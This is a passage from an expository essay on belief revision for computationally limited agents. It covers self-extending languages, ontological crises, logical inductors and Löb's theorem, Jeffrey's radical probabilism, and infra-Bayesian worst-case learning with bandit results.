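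The argument has a gap when computing power is limited, because it covers only alternatives whose probabilities the agent can already state. The agent with the volcano theory was willing to spend resources on a simulation because it expected its probabilities to be better afterwards, though it didn't know what they would be. An agent can likewise have reason to adopt whatever prior it would settle on after a year of calculation. This makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the results, which a logically omniscient agent is not.

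### A language that extends itself

Dai considered letting the language change after he found that his Berry argument defeats any fixed language. He suggested giving the agent a base language and a procedure for extending it. When the agent meets something it cannot describe concisely, it extends the language repeatedly until a short description is possible. Dai left open what the extension procedure should be.

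It is also unclear when the agent should extend its language. The aliens' box in Dai's story answers one question an hour, and describing its first n answers takes only about log2(n) bits beyond a fixed amount of code. Suppose adding a word for "stops" to the language takes 50 bits. The new word then shortens the description only after about 2^50 answers, which would take roughly 130 billion years to collect. An agent that extends its language only to save bits would therefore not do so in Dai's example. It would need to respond to the pattern in how the description grows, and to distinguish that pattern from noise.

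Turing studied a comparable process for axioms in 1939. One can add to Peano arithmetic the statement that its axioms are consistent, then add a similar statement about the enlarged system, and continue past all the finite stages. A program can label many of the infinite stages but not all of them, so the process eventually needs a new method of labelling. Dai's proposal has the same problem. If one definition covers the entire extension procedure, it also defines a prior over everything the extended languages can describe, and the Berry argument applies to that prior. The agent avoids this only if some extensions come from a source outside the definition, such as the people who work with the agent.

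A change of language can also affect what the agent is trying to do. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that its model or its goal used concepts that do not match the real world. For example, eighteenth-century chemists explained heat as a fluid called caloric. An agent told to prevent the loss of caloric would have to decide what the instruction means once it learned that heat is the motion of particles. A designer who tests whether an agent can change its language should therefore check both its predictions and its goals afterwards.

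### What a logical inductor can question

An agent that accepts only what its axioms prove has difficulty trusting even its own later conclusions because of Löb's theorem, which Levine uses to explain how programs can cooperate by proof. Under this theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if A has a proof, then A is true", it also proves A. An agent that used Peano arithmetic and could prove that statement for every A would therefore prove every sentence, including "0 = 1". Demski and Garrabrant describe the same obstacle for an agent that wants to build a more capable successor.

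A logical inductor avoids the obstacle because it bases its trust in its later prices on how prices behave, without needing a general proof. It can therefore endorse future beliefs that contradict its present ones. This trust covers only the sequence of prices that the algorithm defines, so the memory fault in the fourth test gives the inductor no reason to follow the altered beliefs.

A designer can also set up the inductor to treat axioms as provisional. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a purely logical inductor on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, one after another, yields an inductor for Peano arithmetic. This suggests a way to recover from a discovery like Russell's, that Frege's laws are contradictory. If the deductive process included those laws, then once the contradiction appeared, no assignment of truth values would fit the published theorems, and the definition of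 exploitation would become meaningless. If the designer instead conditioned a purely logical inductor on the laws, only the conditional probabilities would become useless. The underlying prices would remain sound, and the agent could condition them on other axioms.

The AI would still have to choose the other axioms. ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, is a stronger theory than Peano arithmetic and proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic learns to assign a high probability that searches for a contradiction in ZFC will fail, just as it does for Peano arithmetic. But the same theorem covers consistent theories that make false claims. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's work implies that it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The inductor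 will also learn to assign a high probability that searches for a contradiction in this theory will fail, so these probabilities are a poor guide to which axioms are true.

The source of theorems, the class of traders and the language stay fixed throughout. If a faulty proof checker reports that 2^67 − 1 is prime, the inductor accepts the report and cannot later doubt it. If recognising a pattern takes longer than any of the traders may run, the inductor may never learn it. The language is slightly flexible, because a designer can include spare symbols and later condition on axioms that give them a meaning. One such symbol could stand for "is a true sentence of arithmetic", but no list of axioms that a program can generate would settle every question about it, so the agent would understand it only in part.

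### Changing beliefs without conditioning

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that learning has to begin from an ideal prior or proceed by conditioning on certainties. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* summarises his view as the claim that probabilistic judgement is basic and does not reduce to anything else. Demski adopts much of this view, but his motive is to allow for agents that change their minds because they have thought for longer.

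The usual argument for conditioning is another Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives e a probability of 0.5 and h a probability of 0.5 given e, but plans to raise h to 0.7 when it learns e. A bookmaker who knows the plan buys a $1 ticket on h from the agent for 50 cents, with a refund if e is false. If e is true, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 70 cents. By also betting 10 cents at even odds that e is false, the bookmaker gains 10 cents whatever happens.

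Demski objects that this argument works only if the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. If h might move to 0.3 instead of 0.7, the bookmaker could end up selling a ticket for 30 cents after buying it for 50. The argument therefore shows that an agent should not plan to depart from conditioning, but not what the agent should do when a long calculation gives a result it did not foresee.

Jeffrey's own rule is a modest extension of conditioning. If experience moves the probability of a claim L to q without making it certain, then

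P_new(h) = q × P(h | L) + (1 − q) × P(h | not L)

After the earthquake swarm, the probability of the volcano theory was 0.514 if the claim L about its prediction was true and 0.053 if it was false. If a colleague's hunch raises the probability of L to 0.7, the theory's probability rises to about 0.38. Updating on several claims this way can give different results depending on the order. Jeffrey therefore also described a version in which each piece of advice multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, so the order makes no difference. This lets an agent learn from an expert whose reasons it cannot represent.

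Jeffrey's rule leaves P(h | L) unchanged. Demski also allows "fluid" updates, in which an agent changes its conditional probabilities after thinking further. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for departures from conditioning for a different reason. Someone who learns that a claim is true may also change their view of what makes it true. For example, a person who learns that a number is composite from a search that found no small factors should shift probability towards large factors. A defender of conditioning could answer that this person has learned more than the bare claim and should condition on all of it. That answer fails only if the agent has no sentence that expresses the rest of what it learned.

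As with a logical inductor, the agent's probabilities must still eventually settle, and the agent must not expect them to rise or fall on average. Demski says that within these limits an agent can in effect decide to have a different prior. It still cannot raise a probability from 0, because a bookmaker could buy a ticket on that claim for nothing and sell it after the probability rose. Logical inductors are less restricted, because their definition permits a limited number of such losses.

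The imaginary Bayesian in "Radical Probabilism" argues that an AI's updates must come from some formula, and that anyone who has the formula can predict them. A bookmaker with enough computing power could indeed run the agent's program in advance and exploit it. Being free to depart from conditioning therefore protects an agent only against opponents who cannot compute its next beliefs before it does. Logical induction makes this limit explicit by restricting its traders to polynomial time.

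### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism changes what counts as a hypothesis so that an agent can do well even if none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy replace each single probability distribution with a convex set of distributions, which contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is then the set of all distributions that make those bits 0, whatever they imply about the other bits. An agent can learn this property even if no program could generate the whole sequence. To choose a policy, the agent calculates each policy's expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result.

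Updating a set of distributions takes more care than updating one. In an example from Diffractor and Kosoy, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In a copying world, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In a reversed world, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to the two worlds. It should say "tails" when the coin lands tails. The table shows its expected reward before the toss for each way of responding to heads.

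| Answer if the coin lands heads | Copying world | Reversed world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the agent cannot randomise, it should plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent disregards the other outcome, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to follow its plan. Diffractor and Kosoy solve this by having the agent keep a record of the reward it expected from the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.5 in the copying world and 0.25 in the reversed one. When the agent includes these amounts, "tails" remains the better answer. This addresses Demski and Garrabrant's concern that if an agent does not update by Bayes's rule, its actions on Monday may work against its actions on Tuesday.

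Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. It chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm sometimes gave a loss of 1,000 instead. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had such a loss in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior of only 1% had one in 65% of runs, while one with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret (its shortfall from the best policy) of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

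The advantage depends on how bad the rival's prior was. The reported regrets imply a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull, so in a risky world the better-paying arm loses more than 9 per pull on average. A Bayesian who knew which arm that was would avoid it once the probability they gave to risky worlds was just over 4%. The experiment therefore shows protection against a severe error in the prior, in a problem with only two arms and a few hypotheses.

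Choosing by the worst case can also prevent learning. In another example from Aryal and colleagues, the agent knows only that one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. It always chooses the second arm, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be using the first arm as bait. The defence is sound if there may be an adversary, but an agent that treated every regularity as possible bait would fail the simplest test of whether it revises its probabilities.

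Infra-Bayesianism makes the test of the list easier to pass, but the list must still contain a true partial description. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner in this position. An adversary chooses any outcomes that the true partial description allows, and the learner competes with someone who knows the description but not the adversary's choices. In a simple version of their method, the learner starts with a very narrow guess about the possible average outcomes of each arm. It plays an arm for a block of rounds and widens the guess if the average result falls outside it. Otherwise, it keeps the guess and chooses the arm with the best worst case.

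The total shortfall of this version grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, and a refined version reduces this to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, the shortfalls would be about 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The refined learner runs in polynomial time when the rewards and the partial descriptions are linear and the arms and outcomes each form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak show that several slight generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. A designer who wants the agent to consider richer partial descriptions may therefore have to accept approximate answers, for which these guarantees no longer hold.
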